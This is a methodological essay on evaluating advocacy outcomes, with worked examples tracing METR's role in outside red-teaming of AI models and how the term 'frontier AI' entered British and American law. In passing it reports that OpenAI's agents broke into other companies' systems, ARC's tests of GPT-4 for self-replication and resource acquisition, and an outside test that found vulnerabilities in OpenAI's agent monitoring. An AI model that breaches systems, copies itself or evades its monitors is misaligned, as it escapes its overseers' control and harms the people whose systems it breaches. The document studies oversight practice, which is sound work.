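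Organisations that otherwise look separate may share a funder. Access Now and EDRi, for example, both had grants from the European AI & Society Fund. Each knows the other's work well enough to comment on it, but if the fund had commissioned a harvest, both would have had an interest in its portfolio looking successful. Waddington and colleagues point out that advocacy groups often have several sources of support, so the harvester should ask about all of them.

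Confidentiality agreements limit what people can confirm. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over publication. Under that kind of control, a tester might be free to say that a test took place but not that its results delayed a release. The harvester should record such a response as "unable to comment", because the tester has neither agreed nor disagreed with the outcome statement. A current employee may be bound by similar terms and also risks losing their job.

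Companies and officials have reasons to exaggerate or deny outside influence. If responsible practices attract staff and customers, as Amodei has argued, a company could benefit from saying that it listened to outside testers. It could also prefer to present a good decision as its own idea. Officials who want to appear open to the public may give credit generously, but less so if critics accuse them of copying a lobbyist's text. Even the change agent may play down its role because, as Waddington and colleagues note, campaigners can lose credibility if the public thinks they are too close to a government or company.

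### Checks that can still work

No single informant in AI policy is likely to be both well informed and completely disinterested, so the harvester can choose people and documents with different weaknesses.

| Check | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee | An inside account of how a company reached a decision | May have a grievance, a confidentiality agreement or shares in the company |
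| Lobbyist who opposed the change | A view of which groups and arguments made a difference | May exaggerate an opponent's power to alarm clients |
| Legislative drafter | Where a phrase came from and when it entered the text | May not know why politicians accepted it |
| Dated document | The order of events and the exact wording | Seldom gives the real reason for a decision |
| Anonymised statement | Answers from people who can't speak openly | Readers can't question the informant themselves |

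An opponent's testimony is valuable when it goes against their interests. A lobbyist who fought the facial recognition ban would have little reason to flatter the groups that campaigned for it. If he says that their evidence won over members of Parliament who had supported his side, his account is more credible than the same claim from an ally. The harvester should still ask him for names and dates, since he could also be guessing why those members changed their minds.

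Legislative drafters can help most when the harvester asks narrow questions. "Did this institute influence the law?" invites an opinion, but a drafter may be able to check the file to answer "Which document did you have in front of you when you wrote this definition?" If the drafter names the institute's paper, an earlier draft without the definition would support the account. The harvester would still need to ask committee members why they wanted the definition.

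Anonymity can protect either the informant or the change agent. If an informant fears for her job, the harvester can describe her by role instead of by name. In a small field, a role as specific as "the former head of biosecurity testing" may be enough to identify her, whereas "a former member of the company's safety team" might describe forty people. To protect the change agent, the harvester can call it "an outside organisation" when asking an informant whether the account is accurate. The informant is then also less likely to confirm the account out of politeness, though an insider may guess which organisation it is.

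The harvester should send questions in advance to former employees who signed confidentiality agreements, so that they can find out what they are allowed to answer. She shouldn't ask them to break the agreements. If a large grant depends on a statement whose public version leaves out confidential details, a second evaluator could read the interview notes under the same confidentiality terms and check that the public version is fair.

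Some statements will have no independent informant. Wilson-Grau and colleagues say the harvester should then report the outcome as unsubstantiated, among the study's limitations. If the only possible informant works for another grantee of the same funder, the harvester should disclose this in the report so that the board can decide how much weight to give the answer.

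## A worked harvest: outside red-teaming at AI companies

The invented funder's first question was what had changed in companies' use of outside red-teaming, and how its grantees had contributed. The same question applies to METR, a real organisation that began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It took its present name in December 2023, when it left ARC to become a separate nonprofit. The harvest below treats METR as the change agent and covers outcomes from January 2023 to November 2026, the same period as the invented design.

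This harvest draws only on public records. Nobody at METR has corrected the statements and no independent informant has checked them, so they are the kind of drafts a harvester would take to the first interviews.

On its website, METR makes only a modest claim about its influence. It writes that it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. It doesn't claim there to have persuaded companies to let outsiders test their models, so the harvester has to look for that contribution without starting from the change agent's own account.

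### Outside testing before 2023

The term "red team" comes from the military, where a red team plays the enemy in an exercise or looks for flaws in a plan. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for authorised attacks on a client's systems.

AI developers use the term more loosely. In the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI borrows a definition of red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by people who adopt an attacker's way of thinking. OpenAI admits that its past use of the term differed somewhat from traditional usage in cybersecurity. For simplicity, it also calls everyone who tested the model a "red teamer", whatever kind of testing they did.

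In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and the model's system card cites earlier work that used outside experts in the same way. Testing by a company's own staff was more common, and most of the leading developers already did some by July 2023, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. METR therefore can't have introduced outside red-teaming to the industry, but it could still have helped to spread the practice, make it more regular or get it into promises and laws.

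### The test of GPT-4

> 1. By March 2023 OpenAI had given ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, so that ARC could test whether the model was able to copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI published a summary of the results in the model's system card.

This is a single observed instance of the practice. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at both tasks, but it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to repeat the work with the final version and its own fine-tuning to judge the released model reliably.

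The outcome is that OpenAI allowed ARC's test and reported it. ARC certainly carried out the activity, the test itself, but its influence on OpenAI's decision is less clear. More than 50 outside experts worked on GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had outside testers without ARC.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that OpenAI tested for self-replication because ARC proposed it. The system card is consistent with this, but it also gives OpenAI's own reasons for worrying that a capable model might seek power, and public records don't show who suggested the test first. On present evidence, ARC plausibly influenced which risks OpenAI tested for, but nothing shows that it influenced the decision to use outsiders.

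### Promises to governments

> 2. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that both insiders and outsiders would red-team their new models more powerful than any then on the market. They agreed to look at several risks, including whether a model could copy itself.

This outcome is a public statement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It commits the companies to draw on independent experts for every major release within its scope and to publish reports that include adversarial testing results. It sets no minimum for the testers' time or access. Fortune (2023) noted that the companies also didn't say who would audit them or hold them accountable.

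The scope was also narrow. A company could release its best model without having to test it if a rival had already released a more powerful one. In September a second group of companies made the same promise in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), but that version covered models more powerful than the company's own previous best.

By July, METR had tested GPT-4. It had also answered a US government consultation on AI accountability in June, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. The best trace of its influence is the mention of models that "self-replicate", the risk that ARC had tested four months earlier. The dates pass the hoop test, but the shared word is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. OpenAI, one of the signatories, had just written about the risk in its own system card, so it could have proposed the idea itself. The idea is also old, since the system card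 traces it back at least to a 1988 computer worm.

The promise to use outside testers has even stronger rival explanations. White House officials acknowledged that some companies were already keeping some of the commitments, KTVZ reported, although this was the first time all of them had agreed to outside testing before release. In March 2023, Anthropic had announced plans to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. METR may have contributed to the mention of self-replication, but no public record connects METR to the promise of outside testing.

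> 3. In May 2024 sixteen AI companies affirmed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul, that they would follow current best practice, including external red-teaming for severe and novel threats.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is another public statement, with a longer list of signatories that includes Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. Under the commitments, companies should also consider results from independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate", so a company that finds outside evaluation inappropriate can skip it without breaking the commitments.

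The paragraph containing the red-teaming clause lists eight practices, which match the eight White House commitments in the same order and often in the same words. The drafters almost certainly worked from the earlier text. The claim that METR contributed to this clause should therefore be dropped, unless a witness can show that METR argued for keeping the clause.

METR has a better claim to the part of the document in which the companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In September 2023 METR had published an explanation and defence of "responsible scaling policies", which tie a company's safeguards to its models' capabilities. The drafters could equally have worked from Anthropic's scaling policy or the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2025) dates to December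 2023. METR might reply that both companies had built on its idea, and a harvester should ask for evidence of that. The thresholds need their own outcome statement, because a company can adopt them without admitting outside testers.

### Repeated evaluations

> 4. Between August 2024 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in eleven published METR evaluations of their models. In the nearly seventeen months before that, METR had published no evaluations done with a developer.

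The clearest evidence of a practice in the harvest is the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which marks each one as a partnership or as done without the company. Of the eleven partnerships, seven cover OpenAI's models, three cover Anthropic's and one covers both. METR also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba three times without their involvement. Those evaluations don't show whether the developers are willing to admit outsiders.

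A partnership on METR's list may not have included testing before release. METR's summaries of its two 2026 evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, have "predeployment" in their titles. For the other nine, a harvester would need to compare the dates of METR's access with the release dates. Because METR compiled the list itself, the harvester should also check each entry against the developer's system card.

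METR contributed to this practice by doing the testing. It also takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts access and free tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. A company may find it easier to agree to a test when a skilled team will do it without charge.

Several things may explain why the evaluations resumed. The Seoul commitments were less than three months old when the first new report appeared. Government institutes had begun testing models before release, which may have made companies more used to letting outsiders in. Companies also faced public criticism. Three days after the Seoul announcement, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. Any of these could have mattered more than METR's own efforts to get access.

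The seventeen months also belong in the separate list of expected changes that did not happen. In July 2023, seven companies had promised outside testing, and METR was an obvious candidate to do it. The entry should cover only METR, because other outsiders were at work in this period. OpenAI reports that more than 70 external experts helped assess GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

### Rules in Europe and Illinois

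> 5. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks.

The code is a written rule that companies choose to accept. The chairs who drafted its safety chapter call it a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Providers can show compliance in other ways. The duties behind the code took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

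The duty to use outside evaluators has two exemptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators. Before finalising the statement, a harvester should replace this summary with the wording of Appendix 3.5 in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

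METR might have influenced the code, because it has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The harvester would need to know when that work began and whether it dealt with the appendix. METR's list of publications includes five replies to US government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025 but none to the Commission. *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, in The Decoder, reports that the first draft of the code already asked for independent expert testing before release, so any influence on the basic idea would have had to come before that draft. The harvester should leave out METR's contribution until somebody finds a dated submission or a drafter who remembers one.

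> 6. In July 2026 Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, which from 2028 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

This rule is binding and applies to the biggest developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers must also publish the audit reports, with redactions, according to *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, the party of the bill's sponsor.

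But an audit under this law examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor could do that largely from documents and interviews, and it isn't red-teaming. Other clauses deal with outside testing of models. The developer's published safety framework must address third-party evaluations, as the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows, and its reports must disclose the extent of "any involvement" by such evaluators. The word "any" suggests that a developer might have none to report, so a harvester would be wrong to file this law under "mandatory red-teaming".

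No public record used here connects METR with the Illinois bill, so the harvester should drop the claim that METR contributed to it. Even for the best-known outside evaluator, that claim needs at least one documented step between its work and the bill's text. The Illinois legislators had the California and New York laws to build on, and Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed the bill while industry trade groups opposed it.

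### Testing a company's own monitoring

> 7. By October 2026, OpenAI had let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend three weeks testing the system it uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour.

This is also a single instance of a practice. METR published the results on 22 October and reported that the two testers had found several new vulnerabilities. They had tested the company's oversight of its models, which outsiders could not have examined through a public product.

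METR's contribution is plausible because it had done the same kind of work at Anthropic in March and could show OpenAI how such a test works. But there are two strong rival explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies in July, which gave OpenAI an urgent reason to have its monitoring checked, and in September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. A dated record of METR's first request would help to separate these explanations, especially if METR had asked before July.

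### Promised and observed practice

Statements 2 and 3 record what companies promised, and statements 4 and 7 record some of what two of those companies did. Several studies have tried to measure how well companies keep their promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments?* scores companies against 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25 of them, or 83.3 per cent, according to EA Crux Project's *Voluntary Industry Commitments*. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 63.3 and Meta 60. Apple, which joined the commitments only in July 2024, scored 13.3.

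The totals are less informative for this harvest than they look, because they cover eight commitments and only one is about red-teaming. All, some or none of OpenAI's five missing indicators might concern outside testing. A harvester should use the scores for the red-teaming commitment alone and find out what a company had to do to earn a point. If mentioning outside experts in a system card was enough, the score would measure disclosure more than testing.

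*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers publish about their tests. It distinguishes tests run before a company adds safeguards to a model, which show what the model can do, from tests run afterwards, which show whether the safeguards work. Most companies reported only one kind. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported tests on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta stated that it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, and reported little else.

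Bowen and colleagues also showed why both kinds matter. They measured four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, then counted how often each complied with harmful requests based on the same questions. GPT-4o and o1 knew the most, each answering 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half the harmful requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Judged by knowledge scores alone, the two models would have seemed equally risky. Like many outsiders, the team had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used a public set of questions instead. The article appeared in July 2025, but it covers models from 2024 and early 2025 and so can't show what companies reported later.

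METR's list is more recent, running to September 2026, but it is partial. All of its joint model evaluations were with OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments. METR has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but the list contains no model evaluation published with any of them. The other fourteen companies may have used other testers, so two out of sixteen is not a compliance rate. Still, METR's work does not show that the industry as a whole has kept its promise.

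The list also has a gap between November 2025 and June 2026. METR spent part of this time reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and testing its monitoring, so the gap need not mean less scrutiny. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can already be dangerous while only the company's staff use it. A count of tests before release would therefore miss the kind of access that METR now seems to value more.

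Companies' own accounts can't establish whether they have kept their commitments, because a signatory has little reason to list the ones it has broken. For example, before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI published an update that described its progress on its commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and reaffirmed that it would keep them.

### The dispute over what counts as red-teaming

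Critics object that "red-teaming" covers tests of very different depth, so a company can adopt the word and change very little. In the records used here, it refers to experts trying out GPT-4 in their own fields, ARC's tests of whether the model could copy itself, and a three-week search for weaknesses in a monitoring system. The Seoul commitments don't make clear which of these the companies had in mind.

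METR says in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. The work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the results to inform release decisions. This admission goes against METR's interest in making its role sound important.

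Researchers outside the companies found similar problems. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed sixteen experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society between January and April of that year. It concluded that the field had no agreed terms or methods, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. Interviewees said that evaluations didn't always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or release decisions.

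The defence is that different problems call for different tests, and a light test can still be useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes three levels of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests take a few days and cover many areas with low accuracy. If they find something worrying, the institute spends one or two weeks on more manual work, including some expert red-teaming. Full expert red-teaming comes last and can take several weeks. It gives the deepest insight but usually covers fewer areas, and testers typically try each scenario only once. A company that used only expert red-teamers could miss a problem that a quick automated test would find.

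This is a good reason not to demand the deepest test of every model, but it doesn't justify using one word for all three levels in a public promise, because readers then can't tell what the company has committed to. The institute also cautions that the science is too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe, so even a long and thorough test supports only a limited claim.

The number of testers doesn't resolve the dispute either. GPT-4 had about 50 outside experts and GPT-4o had 70, which could mean broader coverage, but 70 people with an afternoon each might learn less than two people with three weeks and access to internal systems.

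A harvester can avoid taking sides by recording what the testers were able to do. The table applies this to statement 1.

| Item | What the statement should record | ARC's test of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which versions and systems the testers could use, and whether they could fine-tune the model | Several early versions, but no fine-tuning and no final version |
| Time | When testing began and ended, and how long remained before release | A question for METR or OpenAI |
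| Independence | Who chose and paid the testers, and what else they receive from the company | OpenAI chose its outside experts; METR takes free access and tokens but no payment |
| Publication | Who decides what becomes public, and what the company can remove | ARC worked under a confidentiality agreement; OpenAI published a summary |
| Power to delay | Which results would postpone the release, and who agreed to that beforehand | No formal expectation that the results would affect the decision |

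These details make clear that the statement describes a pilot with limited access and no formal influence on the release. "OpenAI had GPT-4 red-teamed by an independent organisation" would be accurate on its own but would suggest much more. The same five items also make later changes visible. If METR could fine-tune a model in 2026 and publish without the company's approval, that would be a new outcome, even though both companies had used the word "red-teaming" since 2023.

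The last item is the hardest to fill in. Testers rarely have a formal veto, and the Seoul commitments leave the decision to the companies. But a company can agree in advance to postpone a release if an outside test shows a particular capability, or at least to wait for the report. The harvester should record such an agreement separately from any delay, because a company might make the promise and never have to act on it.

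### What interviews would have to settle

For the GPT-4 test, the harvester should ask the OpenAI staff who organised it when they first planned to look for self-replication, and whom they had talked to by then. A plan from before their first contact with ARC would rule out the claim that ARC gave them the idea. ARC's staff should answer the same question separately.

The useful informants on the White House commitments are the officials and company representatives who exchanged drafts. Bruce Reed, then the White House deputy chief of staff, managed the AI policy process and might know who added self-replication to the list. If he names OpenAI, METR may still have contributed indirectly, so the harvester would need to ask OpenAI where its interest in self-replication came from.

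The people who approved METR's access in 2024 could explain why the joint evaluations resumed. The harvester should ask for their reasons before mentioning METR, Seoul or the public criticism. The harvester should also ask METR which requests companies refused, because a list of published evaluations includes only the successes. For the European code, METR would have to say when its contract began, and the drafters would have to say whether they used its work.

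Some of the best-informed people will not be independent. The UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance. Officials at either body could confirm dates and documents, but someone without a financial tie to METR should judge how much its work mattered.

For the board in the invented design, the most important question is whether an outside test ever changed what a company released. The harvester should ask staff involved in release decisions to name a model that the company delayed, restricted or altered because of outside testers, and to show a record from the time. The harvester should also ask METR's staff for the same, and follow up any mismatch between the answers. If neither side can name a case, statements 1, 4 and 7 would still be outcomes, but the board would know only that companies had given testers access, not whether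 they had acted on the findings.

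## A worked harvest: research terms in law and policy

The invented funder's second question was which research terms had entered binding texts, and how its policy grantees had contributed. This section applies that question to a real paper and its 24 authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called the most advanced AI models "frontier AI", and two years later California passed a law whose duties depend on whether a model is a "frontier model". Like the harvest on red-teaming, this one uses only public records, so its statements are drafts to discuss in interviews.

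### Three degrees of uptake

An official text may only *mention* a research term, or it may *adopt the researchers' definition*. It may also make a *legal duty* depend on the term, so that anyone the term applies to has to act differently.

A word search can show that a law uses a research term, but not whether any duties depend on the term or whose definition the law uses. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, had "frontier artificial intelligence models" in its full name, but its duties applied to "covered models", which the bill defined separately. Removing the word "frontier" would not have changed those duties. Legislators can also make a duty depend on a term but write their own definition of it, as California did a year later.

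New wording counts as an outcome only if somebody's conduct or rules changed with it. A minister who starts to say "frontier AI" instead of "advanced AI" may have the same plans as before. The harvester should ask what anybody did, or had to do, after the wording changed that they didn't do before. If the answer is nothing, the new wording belongs in the evidence about contribution.

The invented board would count only legal duties, because its question is limited to binding texts. Mentions and borrowed definitions are still useful, since they can show how a term entered the law.

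### Tracing a term

A harvester can trace a term in five steps:

1. Search for the earliest uses, including those in other fields and with other meanings.
2. Date each text, and each draft of it where drafts survive.
3. Put the definitions side by side and compare them clause by clause.
4. Read drafts and consultation responses to find out when the term entered a text and who had asked for it.
5. Look for citations, and for people who worked on more than one of the texts.

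The first step can quickly disprove a claim about who coined a term. In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Another researcher asked him for a source, and the exchange prompted Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post that traces the phrase through databases. News reports had used it since 2018. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and in April *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was ahead in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic article in the search, from 2019, was by Chinese researchers writing about medicine.

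So neither OpenAI nor the 2023 paper coined the phrase. Anderljung and Korinek, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, nevertheless claim to have "introduced the term" in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2024 article for the website Lawfare. The claim is more plausible if it refers to a new meaning. In the 2018 reports, "frontier" meant little more than "cutting-edge". The 2023 paper applied it to models that might be dangerous.

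Even then the authors were not the first to define it. They quote in a footnote an earlier definition, under which a frontier model is at least about as capable as the best existing models and differs from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. A harvester should therefore test the narrower claim that the authors gave governments a definition of frontier AI based on danger.

### What databases capture and miss

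The search for early uses also shows the limits of databases. Nexis, which holds news articles, returned hundreds of irrelevant results about the "next" or "final" frontier. Scopus returned only nine articles for "frontier AI". It mainly indexes academic journals, books and conference papers, so it can easily miss preprints such as the 2023 paper.

Policy-citation databases such as Overton and Altmetric collect documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks, and match the references in them to research publications. They can lead a harvester to a report from a ministry she would not have thought to check, and give the report's date.

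Searches for citations in policy documents find only a small part of research use. Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx (2016) found that just 1.2 per cent of 191,276 publications on climate change were mentioned in at least one policy document in Altmetric's data. The figure alone doesn't show whether officials ignored the other papers, used them without a reference, or cited them in documents that Altmetric didn't hold.

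The British government's 2023 summit on AI safety is a good example of use without a reference. On the summit's introductory page, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials say that their understanding of frontier AI builds on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", but they don't name any of those actors, so a citation database has nothing to match. Legislators also rarely put references in statutes, so the texts that matter most to the invented board are the least likely to appear in a citation count.

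Databases can exaggerate uptake too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 paper and defines frontier models in almost the same words, but four of its ten authors had also worked on the earlier paper. Where a database includes think tank reports, many of the citations it counts can be from people citing themselves or their colleagues. The harvester should compare author lists before counting a citation as uptake.

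### Two British definitions

The paper, published on 6 July 2023, defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Four days later, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford nonprofit where the paper's lead author works, published a summary on its blog. The summary, *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, worded the definition slightly differently.

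On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defines frontier models by comparing them with other models and doesn't mention danger. On 7 September, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined the models it would study, as UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) reported. By the end of October, the government had published a different definition for the summit.

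| Text, 2023 | Kind of model | Comparison with other models | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 6 July | "Highly capable foundation models" | None | Could pose "severe risks to public safety" |
| GovAI's blog, 10 July | The same | None | Could "severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | "Large-scale machine-learning models" | "Exceed" the most advanced existing models | None |
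| UK taskforce, 7 September | The same as GovAI's blog | None | The same as GovAI's blog |
| UK summit, October | "Highly capable general-purpose AI models" | "Match or exceed" today's most advanced models | None |

The taskforce's definition repeats twenty consecutive words from GovAI's blog. Two people are very unlikely to have written them independently, so this is close to smoking-gun evidence that officials copied GovAI or that both copied the same text. A dated draft could show which happened. The paper's wording is similar but not identical, so a harvester who compared only the paper with the government's text would miss the closest match.

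The summit's definition is closer to the companies' version. Its phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks" matches the Forum's exactly, and both definitions compare models with the most advanced ones available. Only "highly capable" comes from the paper, and that phrase is fairly common. In less than two months, officials had moved from the researchers' wording towards the companies'.

This does not prove lobbying. The government was discussing the summit with leading AI companies from September, but an official could have found the Forum's definition online. There was also a practical reason to prefer that definition, since one based on danger requires somebody to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and some of them preferred a definition based on pushing the limits of AI capabilities.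 They may therefore still have influenced the summit's version.

### Authors who also worked for the companies

The researchers and the companies overlap here, though a harvester would normally treat the companies as a rival explanation to the researchers' influence. Seven of the paper's 24 authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. OpenAI published the paper on its website the day it came out, as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind's owner, Google, helped found the Forum. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) described it as possibly the first true AI lobby.

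Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the connection in their blog post, writing that the involvement of company staff naturally raised concerns about bias and that "this suspicion is healthy". The paper also includes a warning that not every author endorses all of its claims.

An OpenAI employee can therefore be part of both the change agent, as an author, and the rival explanation, as a company representative. The harvester should ask each author what they personally did, such as drafting the definition or presenting it to officials, and who they were working for at the time. The outcome statement should also mention the company authors, because "independent researchers defined the term" would be misleading.

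### A new name and a possible change of mission

The taskforce's new name is not an outcome by itself. The UK government told Parliament in a written statement that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, but an organisation can acknowledge a role it already has without doing anything differently.

But the same statement describes the taskforce's original purpose as helping the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) describes its mission as building a research team to evaluate risk, so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework". If the taskforce did move from helping the UK adopt AI to evaluating its risks, that change is a more important outcome than the name.

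A harvester would need the original terms of reference, early job advertisements and budgets to find out whether and when the work changed. If the evaluation team was already hiring in June 2023, the paper can't have caused the change. The invented board would not count this outcome under its second question in any case, because the taskforce made no binding rules.

### "Frontier" in American law

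American officials had encountered the term by the summer of 2023. The day after the paper appeared, GovAI answered a White House consultation on AI with *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, followed on 20 July with *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023), which concentrates on "frontier" systems. Anderljung was affiliated with both organisations, so the responses were not independent uses of the term.

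Yet President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models" instead. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The paper gives the same figure in an appendix, as an example of a threshold that regulators could use rather than a definite recommendation. A harvester who searched the order only for "frontier" would miss this possible contribution. Before claiming it, a harvester would need to check who else had proposed the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

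In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and set up a working group on "AI frontier models", which published its final report in June 2025. The next bill, Senate Bill 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

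According to the same analysis, the bill's official subject was "large developers" of AI models. Amendments of 5 September 2025 then added the Transparency in Frontier AI Act and applied its main duties to large developers of frontier models. "Frontier" may have entered the operative text only three and a half weeks before the governor signed the bill. A harvester should compare the versions before and after the amendments and ask whoever wrote them why they made the change.

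The outcome statement could read:

On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of "frontier models" to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) confirms the date and the threshold. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This legal duty depends on the term, since a company can find out whether it has the duty only by checking whether its model meets the definition.

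However, California did not adopt the paper's main definition. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) kept the term "foundation model" but replaced the clause about danger with an amount of computing power. The danger appears instead in the legislature's findings, which link the care that developers should take to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

Anderljung and colleagues would have had little reason to object. They had admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and they wanted one that developers could apply before training a model. A computing threshold meets that need. The law also omits their most demanding idea, that developers might need a licence. The Assembly's analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

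New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses the term "frontier model". As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the definition required more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, the same two figures as in California's vetoed bill. Later amendments brought the Act closer to Senate Bill 53. The paper had estimated in 2023 that 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million or more. That estimate was based on public prices, and anyone else could have worked it out, so the matching figures are only weak evidence of the paper's influence.

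On these records, the contribution section for California should be modest:

A paper published in July 2023 defined "frontier AI models" and mentioned 10^26 operations as a possible legal threshold. Public records do not show that California's drafters took the term or the threshold from the paper. Other likely sources are the executive order of October 2023, Senate Bill 1047, the governor's working group and the bill's three sponsors.

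The claim that the paper on frontier AI influenced the British taskforce's definition is much stronger, but that definition imposed no legal duty. The best place to look for a missing link is California's working group. If its members cited the paper when they recommended a threshold, or if one of the paper's authors advised them, the claim about California would have a documented step. The harvester should trace the term "foundation model" in the same way. British officials credited it to a Stanford research centre, and Stanford researchers also helped to lead California's working group. The Stanford group may therefore have a better claim to the wording of the law than the paper on frontier AI.

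### "Safety case" and the problem of borrowing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers used the term long before anyone applied it to advanced AI. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that North Sea operators submit safety cases, and British regulations have required them since the 1990s.

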